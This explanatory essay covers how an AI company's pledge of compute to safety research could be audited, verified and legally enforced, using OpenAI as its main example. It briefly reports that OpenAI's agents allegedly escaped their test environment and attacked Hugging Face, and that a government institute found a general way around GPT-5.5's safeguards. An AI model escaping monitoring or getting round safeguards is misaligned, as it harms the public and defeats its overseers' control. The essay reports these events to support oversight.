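The same calculation works for compute. If a company with 1,000 chips pledges 20%, it could give its safety team 200 chips around the clock or 800 chips for six hours a night. Both supply 4,800 chip-hours a day. But measured against a steady 200 chips, the night-time offer meets the pledge for only six of every 24 hours, or 25%. That would be a problem for a team running a long experiment, though perhaps not for one whose jobs can spread across 800 chips.

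Hourly reporting would be easier for compute than for electricity, because the software that assigns chips to jobs already records when each job starts and stops. A rigid hourly target would still be a mistake, since researchers often need many chips one week and few the next. It would be more useful to report how many chips the safety team could reserve, for how long, and how often the company took them back early.

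## How a compute share could be audited

To test a claimed share of compute, an auditor has to check both the amount counted and the total it is a share of. Most of the records already exist, because a company needs them to pay its bills and run its clusters, but it is harder to judge what each job was for.

Suppose a company owns 30,000 H100s and rents another 20,000. It pledged 20% of the chip-hours it uses in a calendar year to safety research and reports that it gave exactly that. All figures for this company are invented.

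| | Chip-hours in the year |
|---|---|
| 50,000 chips for 8,760 hours | 438 million |
| Idle or out of service | 88 million |
| Used (the base) | 350 million |
| Counted as safety research | 70 million (20%) |

### From the chip list to the job records

The auditor starts with a list of every chip the company owned or rented during the year, with its location and dates in service. The company has a reason to leave chips off this list, because a smaller total makes the safety share larger. To find omissions, the auditor has to pick chips at random in the data centre and look for their serial numbers on the list. If 2% of the chips in the building are missing from the list, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

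An auditor could also pick serial numbers from the list and look for the chips. This would catch the opposite problem, such as broken machines that the company lists as the safety team's. Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. The paper recommends that inspectors check that the equipment works and look for signs that the labels were tampered with.

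The auditor then compares the list with invoices. Renting 20,000 chips for a full year comes to 175.2 million chip-hours. If cloud providers billed the company for 219 million, the list is missing an average of 5,000 rented chips. The auditor should get the bills directly from the providers, since the company could leave one out, and should ask about contracts that affiliates signed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) reports that providers already record which hardware each customer used and for how many hours, and that customers would find these records very hard to alter.

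The auditor can use electricity bills to check the list of chips the company owns. An H100 draws at most 1,656 watts, including cooling and electrical losses, so 30,000 of them draw at most about 50 megawatts. If the building averaged 55 megawatts, something not on the list was using power. A lower bill is weak evidence that the list is complete, because unlisted chips could be using power that idle listed chips aren't.

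Auditors could also roughly check a company's list of chips against its public statements. OpenAI put its 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts, which would run about 1.15 million H100s if the figure includes cooling. If OpenAI gave an auditor a list of half a million, it would have to explain the gap.

The auditor then takes job records from the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. A scheduler typically records who started each job, the project it belonged to, how many chips it used, and when it started and stopped. The auditor should export these records directly instead of accepting a spreadsheet, and check that used, idle and out-of-service hours add up to 438 million. Chips that serve customers may run outside the scheduler, in which case the auditor needs separate logs for them.

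AI companies probably have such records. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it had tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter since January 2025, which would be hard to do without a record of each experiment.

Someone could change the records before the auditor sees them. To make such changes detectable, the company could send the auditor a hash of the job log every day. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The auditor should also look at when staff applied the labels. If the company relabelled 5 million chip-hours as safety research in the last week of December, the auditor should check those jobs separately.

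### A sample of 400 jobs

The 70 million chip-hours that the company counts as safety research might come from 40,000 jobs, too many to examine one by one. So the auditor picks 400, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours. One way to do this is to line up all the jobs end to end, start at a random point, and pick the job at every 175,000th chip-hour. If no job is larger than that, the 400 picks will all be different jobs.

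Sampling every job with equal probability would work badly when a few jobs are much larger than the rest. Suppose a company counts 900 jobs of 100 chip-hours and 100 jobs of 10,000 chip-hours. If 15 of the large jobs are mislabeled, the errors affect 1.5% of jobs but almost 14% of chip-hours. An equal-probability sample would contain mostly small jobs and might include few or none of the errors.

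For each job in the sample, a reviewer reads the company's record of the job's purpose, looks at the code and results, and talks to the person who ran it. The reviewer then decides whether the job fits the pledge's definition of safety research. Suppose 60 of the 400 jobs don't fit, perhaps because they were product tests or ordinary capability experiments.

The error rate is 60 ÷ 400, or 15%. Because larger jobs were more likely to be selected, this is an estimate of the share of counted chip-hours that are wrongly labelled. The corrected share is 20% × (1 − 0.15) = 17.0%. The base stays the same because the wrongly labelled jobs still used the company's chips.

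A different 400 jobs would have given a slightly different answer. For a claimed share *s*, an error rate *e* and a sample of *n* jobs, the approximate 95% range is:

*s*(1 − *e*) ± 1.96 × *s* × √(*e*(1 − *e*) ÷ *n*)

Here the square root is about 0.018, so the margin is 0.7 percentage points and the range is about 16.3% to 17.7%. If the auditor drew many such samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the share the auditor would find by reviewing every counted job.

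Halving the margin would take four times as many jobs. With 100 jobs and the same error rate, the range would be 15.6% to 18.4%, already enough to show that the company missed 20%. A larger sample is worth paying for when the size of the shortfall matters. If the company had a $1 billion compute budget and owed a rebate for any shortfall, 0.7 points would be worth $7 million.

If the reviewers found no errors in 400 jobs, the auditor could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.75%, which would put the share at 19.85% or more.

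The formula assumes that reviewers judge every label correctly. Suppose they agree on the 60 errors but disagree about whether another 20 jobs are safety research or product work. Rejecting those as well would lower the share to 16.0%. That one-point difference is larger than the sampling margin, and only a clearer definition would reduce it. Two people should therefore review each job independently, and the auditor should publish how often they disagreed.

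The company might also have labelled some safety research as something else. If 1% of the other 280 million chip-hours were safety research, the share would rise by 0.8 percentage points. An auditor checking only whether the company exaggerated can ignore this, but the company could pay for a second sample if it wants that research counted.

A correct label doesn't prove that a job was useful. A company that is short of its target in December could run the same safety test 50 times on idle chips. Reviewers should look for repeated jobs and ask what the company learned from them.

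### Omissions from the base

All 400 jobs come from the records that the company counted as safety research, so even a perfect review of them can't reveal a cluster that the company left out of the base. Here, the invoices showed 5,000 rented chips missing from the base. If those chips were busy 80% of the time, like the others, they add about 35 million chip-hours.

| | Counted | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
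| Company's claim | 70.0 million | 350 million | 20.0% |
| After removing wrongly labelled jobs | 59.5 million | 350 million | 17.0% |
| After adding the missing chips | 59.5 million | 385 million | 15.5% |

The final share of 15.5% lies outside the range of 16.3% to 17.7% because that range accounts only for sampling error. An auditor who reported the range without checking the base would be precise but wrong.

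If the company has no job records for the missing chips, the auditor could assume that they ran without stopping, which would lower the share to 15.1%. Likewise, a job with no record of its purpose shouldn't count as safety research. These two rules give the company a reason to keep good records, because any gap lowers its reported share.

Some exclusions may be legitimate. For instance, a pledge might leave out chips that a cloud partner uses to serve its own customers. The auditor should list each exclusion and its size, so that readers who disagree can add it back to the base.

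Last, the auditor should report the exceptions, meaning everything that didn't match. The report should describe the 60 wrongly labelled jobs, the 5,000 missing chips and any records the company couldn't produce, and explain how each affected the share. It should also show any patterns in the errors. If 45 of the 60 labelling errors came from one product team, the company can fix the cause, and the auditor can check that team's jobs more closely next year.

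### How much assurance an accountant gives

A company can announce that accountants have checked its figure without explaining how thoroughly they checked it. International standards for accountants distinguish three kinds of engagement:

| Engagement | Work on the 20% claim | What the accountant might report |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | The checks that the accountant and client agreed on | "We examined 400 jobs and found 60 with the wrong label" |
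| Limited assurance | Mostly questions to staff and comparisons with other figures | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the share is materially wrong" |
| Reasonable assurance | Tests of records and systems, and evidence from outside the company | "In our opinion, the share is fairly stated" |

With agreed-upon procedures, the accountant reports facts and gives no opinion on whether the 20% is right. This can be useful if the procedures are good, but the company helps choose them. It could ask the accountant only to confirm that 70 million divided by 350 million is 20%. The report would be accurate, but the company could mislead people by calling its pledge "independently checked".

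In limited assurance, the accountant gives a conclusion but does much less work than in a full audit. The accountant might compare the safety team's compute with the team's size and with last year's figure, and investigate only if something looked odd. Such checks could easily miss both the wrong labels and the rented chips.

Reasonable assurance is the level of assurance that investors get from an audit of a company's annual accounts. It is high but not absolute, because the accountant works from samples and a determined fraud can go undetected.

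Both kinds of assurance depend on materiality, which is how large an error has to be before it matters to readers. If the accountant sets that threshold at half a percentage point, the company can't get a clean opinion on a claim of 20% when the evidence points to 15.5%. In practice, the company would probably correct the figure to 15.5% before publishing it and then get a clean opinion. A clean opinion therefore means the reported share is accurate, even if the company has missed its target.

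The best arrangement for now is probably to combine assurance on the amount of compute with agreed-upon procedures on its purpose. Chip lists, invoices and job logs are ordinary business records, so an accountant should be able to give reasonable assurance on the base and on the total hours of the jobs labelled as safety. Whether those labels are right is more a matter of judgement. Few accountants can tell alignment research from product work, but they could bring in technical experts or rely on outside assessors who already work inside the company. Until reviewers agree on most labels, publishing the sample results as findings from agreed-upon procedures would be more honest than giving an opinion.

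### Limits, minimums and shares

Researchers have worked on verifying the use of compute for several years, mostly to help governments find out whether someone has broken a rule against dangerous AI development. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect large training runs that break agreed rules. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that a declared training run could have produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could understate how many they owned.

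Later work covers more kinds of rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on locating chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and checking that the results of model tests are authentic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses five families of possible international agreements. None of these proposals was designed to show that a company gave a minimum share of its chips to safety research.

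A minimum is in some ways easier to verify than a limit. Inspectors checking a limit have to rule out hidden activity everywhere, whereas a company with a minimum to meet only has to prove that it did enough, and it has a strong incentive to cooperate.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between checking that a company's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete, as nuclear inspectors do. If a rule only requires a company to run certain jobs, they say, it is enough to check that the declared jobs ran as described.

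A pledge of 70 million chip-hours is close to that kind of rule. Once the company has proved that it ran 70 million chip-hours of safety research, it doesn't matter what its other chips did. Auditing a pledge of 20% also requires a complete count of the company's compute, because every chip the company hides raises its reported share. A fixed amount is therefore easier to audit than a share, although it becomes less significant as the company grows.

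### Methods that carry over

Of the methods for verifying treaties, those for finding hidden chips are the easiest to apply to a compute share, because a company that inflates its share and a government that breaks a treaty both want to understate how much compute they have. An auditor could check the company's list of chips against the manufacturer's shipments, using the supply-chain records that Shavit proposes.

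Avellar and Grunewald's proposed audits of cloud providers could also be used to check a pledge. The provider would calculate each customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they were active and the fraction of peak speed they reached, then check the result against the chip-hours it billed. The same calculation would work for each team inside a company. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective but relatively invasive, and note that customers could avoid it by spreading work across several providers. An auditor of a pledge would therefore need the bills from every provider the customer used.

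Electricity meters on servers could confirm how many chip-hours a company used. Baker and colleagues think counting chip-hours needs no significant new research. Estimating the number of operations is harder, because the energy each operation takes depends on the chip and the job. That is a practical reason to audit a pledge in chip-hours, with published weights for different chips.

Another approach checks a data centre's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector record a hash and a time for all data that enters or leaves the data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. This could help reveal undeclared jobs, but other methods would be needed to check whether the declared jobs comply with the rules.

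Sampling can also confirm that a job did the work a company claims. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes research systems that check bills for AI services by verifying a sample of training steps or customer requests. An auditor could use such a system to check a pledge of API credits, where the recipient sees the charge but not how much computing the provider did.

Many of the more elaborate methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both on-chip and external monitoring until much more research is done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that readings from a chip's own counters come from hardware the operator controls, and that the tamper-resistant versions inspectors would need don't exist yet.

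A company that has made a pledge would find it harder than a state to deceive an auditor. Its suppliers keep their own records, its employees can talk to the auditor, and it may face legal trouble if it lies to investors. Checking ordinary invoices and job logs against each other would probably catch most exaggeration.

Talking to employees may be the cheapest method. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among their methods, partly because both need little new technology. Most of what outsiders know about the compute that OpenAI's Superalignment team received came from people who worked on or near the team. Interviews would be less useful for judging the base, since few researchers know how many chips the company has in total.

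### Why a chip cannot show purpose

An auditor can't use any of the technical methods to determine why someone ran a job. Shavit acknowledges that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal use require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Similarly, a safety team that trains a deceptive model to test a lie detector may use the chips in exactly the same way as a team improving a chatbot.

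Software can sort jobs into broad types. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which a program trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs identified AI jobs with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. They warn that the results may be worse in real data centres, where jobs vary more and some customers may disguise their work. Even a perfect program of this kind could not identify safety research, because it would only distinguish stages such as training, fine-tuning and serving customers, and safety research can involve all of them.

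This kind of sorting could still catch a crude error. If a job labelled as an interpretability experiment appears to have spent the month answering customers' questions, the auditor should ask about it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power readings alone can't even distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

Cloud providers can't supply the missing information either, because they normally don't look at customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues discuss "confidential computing", in which protected areas of a chip let a customer prove a fact about a job without revealing the rest. A company could perhaps use this to prove that it ran a particular safety test, but someone would still have to decide whether that test counted as research under the pledge.

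### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has built a system, Control Room, that could supply part of the evidence. It announced the system on November 9, 2026, as a way to track research jobs and stop dangerous ones. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job gets a unique ID. When a job needs output from a model, it sends its ID to the software running the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone stops the job, the software starts refusing its requests within 35 seconds.

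An auditor could pick 400 of the IDs and ask for the scheduler's record of each job. The system should also make it hard to run research jobs without recording them. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI regularly checks whether anyone is running models outside Control Room. If Control Room fails, the software blocks all model requests until it recovers. This rule already covered research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

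But Control Room doesn't produce a compute share. OpenAI hasn't said that it records the number or type of chips a job uses. The system controls requests for model output, so an ID may be of little use for measuring the compute a job uses for other things, such as updating a model's weights. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a stopped job may keep running without any further output from the model. Its chips could therefore stay busy after Control Room has marked the job as stopped.

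Control Room also covers only research, not the separate systems that serve customers. If a pledge is a share of all the company's compute, the auditor would need another source of data for a large part of that compute.

OpenAI requires a "safety case", an argument that a job is safe to run, for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including jobs meant to make a model better at coding. Counting every job with a safety case as safety research would be an easy mistake, and it would include nearly all of OpenAI's work on agents.

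Control Room could be much more useful for an audit if OpenAI required researchers to state a job's purpose when they request an ID and linked the ID to the scheduler's record of chip-hours. The company has given no sign that it plans to do this. CIOL reports that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results for Control Room or said how often it has stopped a job, so outsiders can't yet judge how complete the system's records are.

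### Confidentiality and cost

A company has good reasons not to publish its job records, which could reveal which models it is training, which experiments it has given up on and how many chips it can spare. Records of safety jobs may be especially sensitive, since some of these jobs involve searching for ways to make a model misbehave.

An auditor can see this information without publishing it. With sampling, the company has to open the files on only 400 of 40,000 jobs. Baker and colleagues also describe a low-tech arrangement in which a company uses a supervised computer to show employees information such as its allocation of compute across projects. Employees check the parts they know about, and an inspector takes away only a hash, to confirm that the company has made the same claims elsewhere. An auditor could use this arrangement to ask safety researchers whether the records of their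 own jobs are right.

Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns which chips less sensitive than information about how the chips are used. OpenAI has published its total capacity for three years, and Anthropic has published the share of research compute that went to safety in one week. These disclosures make it harder for either company to argue that all such figures must stay secret.

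A cautious company could publish only ratios, such as the safety share, along with the auditor's report. But if the safety share is 16% and a researcher mentions that the safety team has 8,000 chips, anyone can work out that the company has 50,000 in total.

A share alone also doesn't show whether the amount of safety compute rose or fell. Suppose a company's share falls from 20% to 10% in a year. The company may have halved its safety compute, or the rest of its compute may have grown. Readers could tell which if the company published an index of its total compute, which would not disclose the total itself. If the index is 100 in the first year and 250 in the second, safety compute rose from 20 to 25 on the same scale. A company that wants to keep its current growth rate secret could publish the index a year late.

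An audit costs little relative to a large pledge. If two people each spend two hours on each of the 400 jobs, the review takes 1,600 hours, or $480,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. If the checks on chips, invoices and logs cost about the same, the whole audit costs roughly $1 million. That is about 0.7% of the value of the 70 million chip-hours the company claims, which are worth $140 million at $2 each.

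The same audit would make little sense for a gift of $2 million in cloud credits, because it would cost half as much as the gift. For a small pledge, the recipient could instead confirm how many chip-hours it received, and an accountant could check that number against the provider's usage records.

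## Who checks now, and what follows a missed pledge

No AI company appears to have commissioned an audit of a compute pledge. Several outside groups examine the companies' safety work, but they mostly study how models behave or what companies publish, and neither shows how many chips a safety team received.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will work with it as "embedded assessors". They get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation has its own task and terms, which Zvi sets out:

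| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not final |
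| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

None of these assessments covers how OpenAI divides its compute. A researcher might tell Apollo that an alignment team received half the chips it was due, but Apollo could publish this only if it established the fact independently or OpenAI formally attested to it. The access that OpenAI has listed for Apollo doesn't include the scheduler's records, so Apollo would probably have to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but not the shortfall itself.

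OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal only because a finding is unfavourable. A company might well consider how it allocates its chips confidential.

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and can talk freely only to employees the company has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

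Zvi welcomes the assessments and considers the partners credible, but thinks the access falls far short of Altman's promise. He also points out that none of the assessors checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a compute pledge, this omission matters more than the missing Slack access, because an assessor with a narrow technical task has no reason to request the records needed to check the pledge.

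OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Short trials are a reasonable way to start, and six people can't investigate a whole company in four months. But OpenAI could have added a basic check of its compute allocation without giving every assessor the same access as an employee.

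Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's pledge to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Such evaluators might be able to compare Anthropic's published figures for safety compute with its job records, depending on the agreements Anthropic signs. OpenAI's agreements show that a contract can grant narrower access than the company announced.

### The White House Accord and government testers

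OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. The Accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls, which may not include checking the records needed to verify a compute pledge. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for stopping a dangerous training run without checking how many chips its alignment researchers get. A company could close this gap by making its compute target one of the controls that the auditor tests. The auditor still couldn't force the company to meet the target, because the Accord isn't legally binding.

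Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models, not budgets, and companies don't have to follow their advice. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. If a government institute can't always confirm that a company has fixed a known fault, it is even less likely to notice a missed compute target that nobody has asked it to examine.

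### What the scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collect public evidence and send companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered for the summer 2026 edition. Seven experts then grade the areas they know about and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

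None of the 37 indicators measures the share of compute that goes to safety. One tracks published safety research, and another assesses support for outside researchers, including funding and access to models. A company could do well on both while giving its own alignment team very few chips. The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

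The overall grade would show little sign of a missed pledge, even if reviewers knew about it. Each area counts for a sixth of the total. OpenAI has a D+ for existential safety, worth about 1.3 points. If reviewers lowered that to an F because of a broken compute pledge, OpenAI's overall score would fall from 2.28 to about 2.06, which is still a C.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues instead compared companies with their own promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the White House, beginning with seven companies in July 2023. The researchers broke the commitments down into specific criteria and scored each company on whether its public disclosures met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 of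 the 16 scored zero.

The study could score only what companies had disclosed, so a zero doesn't prove that a company left its models unprotected. For the same reason, OpenAI's 83% doesn't show whether it kept its compute pledge. OpenAI announced that pledge in the same month as the White House commitments, but it wasn't one of them. Those commitments included research on AI's risks to society without specifying an amount, so a company could satisfy that part with a small team.

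### Leaks and former staff

There is no formal check on whether OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge, so the main evidence still comes from leaks and former staff. Their accounts came out only when the Superalignment team was closing or afterward, too late to help the team.

Staff also take risks when they share information. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi, the stated grounds involved inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. He thinks the firings, justified or not, could discourage others from cooperating with outsiders. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

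The details of a pledge can also change when people repeat leaked figures about it. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, mainly over harm it says ChatGPT has done to users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), citing the New Yorker, alleges that Altman pledged 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on misaligned AI, and that the company gave only 1% to 2%. But the complaint dates the pledge to 2022 instead of 2023 and leaves out the limit to compute "secured to date". Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* gives the correct date but also omits the limit. If the compute allegation became important in court, OpenAI could object that Florida had compared the team's share with a larger promise than the company made.

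### When a promise binds like a contract

A public announcement usually isn't a contract. American courts generally look for an agreement in which each side gives something in return, and a blog post about internal research offers the public nothing to accept. Elon Musk dealt directly with OpenAI as a co-founder and donor, and later sued it for abandoning what he said were its founding promises. The court still dismissed his claim for breach of an express contract without allowing him to amend it, as his *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) acknowledges.

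Someone who has acted on a promise has a better chance of enforcing it. Under promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise if the company should have expected someone to rely on it, that person did rely on it, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. A researcher who turned down another job because OpenAI promised chips for alignment work might try this argument. But the researcher would have to show what OpenAI had promised and by when, and the 2023 announcement had no yearly schedule. California also lets workers claim double damages from an employer that persuades them to move for a job by lying about the kind of work, but they would have to prove that the employer knew the statement was false when it made it.

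Pledges to charities are somewhat easier to enforce. Many American courts will uphold one if the charity took on costs because of it, and a few will do so without proof that it did. Suppose a company promises a university laboratory $5 million of compute, and the laboratory spends $800,000 hiring people to use it. If the company backs out, a court might award the full $5 million or only the $800,000, depending on the state and on what the judge considers fair. English courts generally won't enforce a promise of a gift unless the donor put it in a formal deed or received something in return.

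A signed agreement with the recipient would avoid most of these problems. A company that pledges compute to its own staff has no outside recipient, so it could sign one with an independent charity that has the right to sue for any shortfall.

### Deception, investors and the terms of 2025

Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if there is no contract. A missed target isn't enough by itself, because the company may have intended to meet it. The FTC's case would be stronger if the company never meant to keep the promise, or later claimed to be keeping it when it wasn't. The company could still object that few people buy a chatbot subscription because of its research budget.

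The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, agreed to an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's attorney general has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on it or lost money. The law can also cover statements about a company's conduct, not just its products. In 2002, the California Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed over Nike's public claims about conditions in its suppliers' factories. A company that reports a false share of safety compute could face a similar lawsuit, particularly if it uses the figure in its marketing.

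Penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted a misleading pledge as one violation, the fine would be trivial. In a case over surgical mesh, courts fined Johnson & Johnson $302 million by counting each misleading communication as a violation, at $1,250 each.

Securities law will matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public. A company that makes an important false statement in the registration document for its shares can be liable to investors, even for an honest mistake. The special protection US law gives companies' forecasts doesn't apply to an initial public offering. A statement such as "We give 20% of our compute to safety research" is specific enough to be false. A vague statement such as "we are committed to safety" is hard to challenge because courts often treat it as ordinary promotion.

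Investors might not lose money when a company misses a compute pledge. A company that says it gives 20% of its compute to safety but gives 2% has more chips for paying customers and may earn higher profits. Its share price would fall only if disclosure of the shortfall led to something costly, such as fines or the loss of important staff. Securities law therefore protects people who bought shares much better than people who wanted the safety research.

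OpenAI also has obligations to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who allowed its 2025 restructuring in return for written commitments. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider its mission and not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can require safeguards or stop a model's release. The published terms set no minimum for safety compute, but the committee can review OpenAI's safety practices, so it could ask how much compute alignment research receives and order an audit. OpenAI would find it harder to abandon these commitments than a pledge in a blog post, because the attorneys general can take it to court.

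### California's case against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026, the day OpenAI announced the embedded assessments. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face.

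In the introduction to its complaint, California attacks promises about monitoring and secure testing, not amounts of compute. But its argument could extend to a compute pledge, because the state treats public assurances about internal research as business statements that can deceive people. If a court agrees, a company that falsely reported its safety compute would find it harder to argue that consumer law doesn't cover its research.

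The state also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers everyone who depends on connected computers. It is asking for court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

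OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

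Florida's complaint mentions the compute pledge only in its account of Altman's management. Its list of deceptive statements includes claims that ChatGPT is safe and was adequately tested, but not the 20% pledge. The state may have decided that ChatGPT's users cared more about the product than about the company's research. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the lawsuit, according to Fortune (2026).

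### Whether enforcement would discourage pledges

Companies may promise less if they have to pay for falling short. Suppose a company thinks the share of compute it can give to safety is equally likely to be anything from 10% to 30%, depending on customer demand. Each percentage point it promises brings $10 million of goodwill, and each point it falls short brings a $40 million fine. Promising one more point is worthwhile as long as the chance of missing it is below a quarter, so the company promises 15%. With a fine of $100 million a point, it would promise 12%. With no fine, it would promise 30%, even though it expects to deliver 20% on average.

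In this example, enforcement halves the promise without reducing the compute researchers get. Researchers may even get more, because a company facing a fine has a reason to protect the safety team's chips when customers want them. A smaller promise that researchers can plan around seems better than a larger, unreliable one.

The greater danger is that companies will stop using numbers. The 15% promise is worth $125 million to the company after expected fines of $25 million. If a vague promise would earn more goodwill than that, the company will make the vague one, which nobody can prove it has broken. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" resources in its ability to intervene when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The statement might be true, but it gives researchers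 no amount they can hold the company to.

Companies can also retreat from ambitious promises when enforcement is weak. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own as their models approached dangerous limits. Some cited competition as a reason. Unenforced pledges also put careful companies at a disadvantage. If nobody checks, a company that promises 10% and delivers it looks less committed than one that promises 20% and delivers 2%. Recruits may then choose the wrong employer, and legislators may decide that they don't need to set a minimum.

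The best compromise is probably to punish false reports severely and missed targets lightly. A company that promised 20%, delivered 14% and promptly explained why might have to make up the difference the following year. If it delivered 14% but reported 20%, it should face the full penalties for deception. Consumer law already makes a similar distinction, since an honest plan that fails isn't usually deceptive. But a company that makes a voluntary pledge generally has no legal duty to report on it afterwards, so a company that misses its target may be safest publishing nothing.
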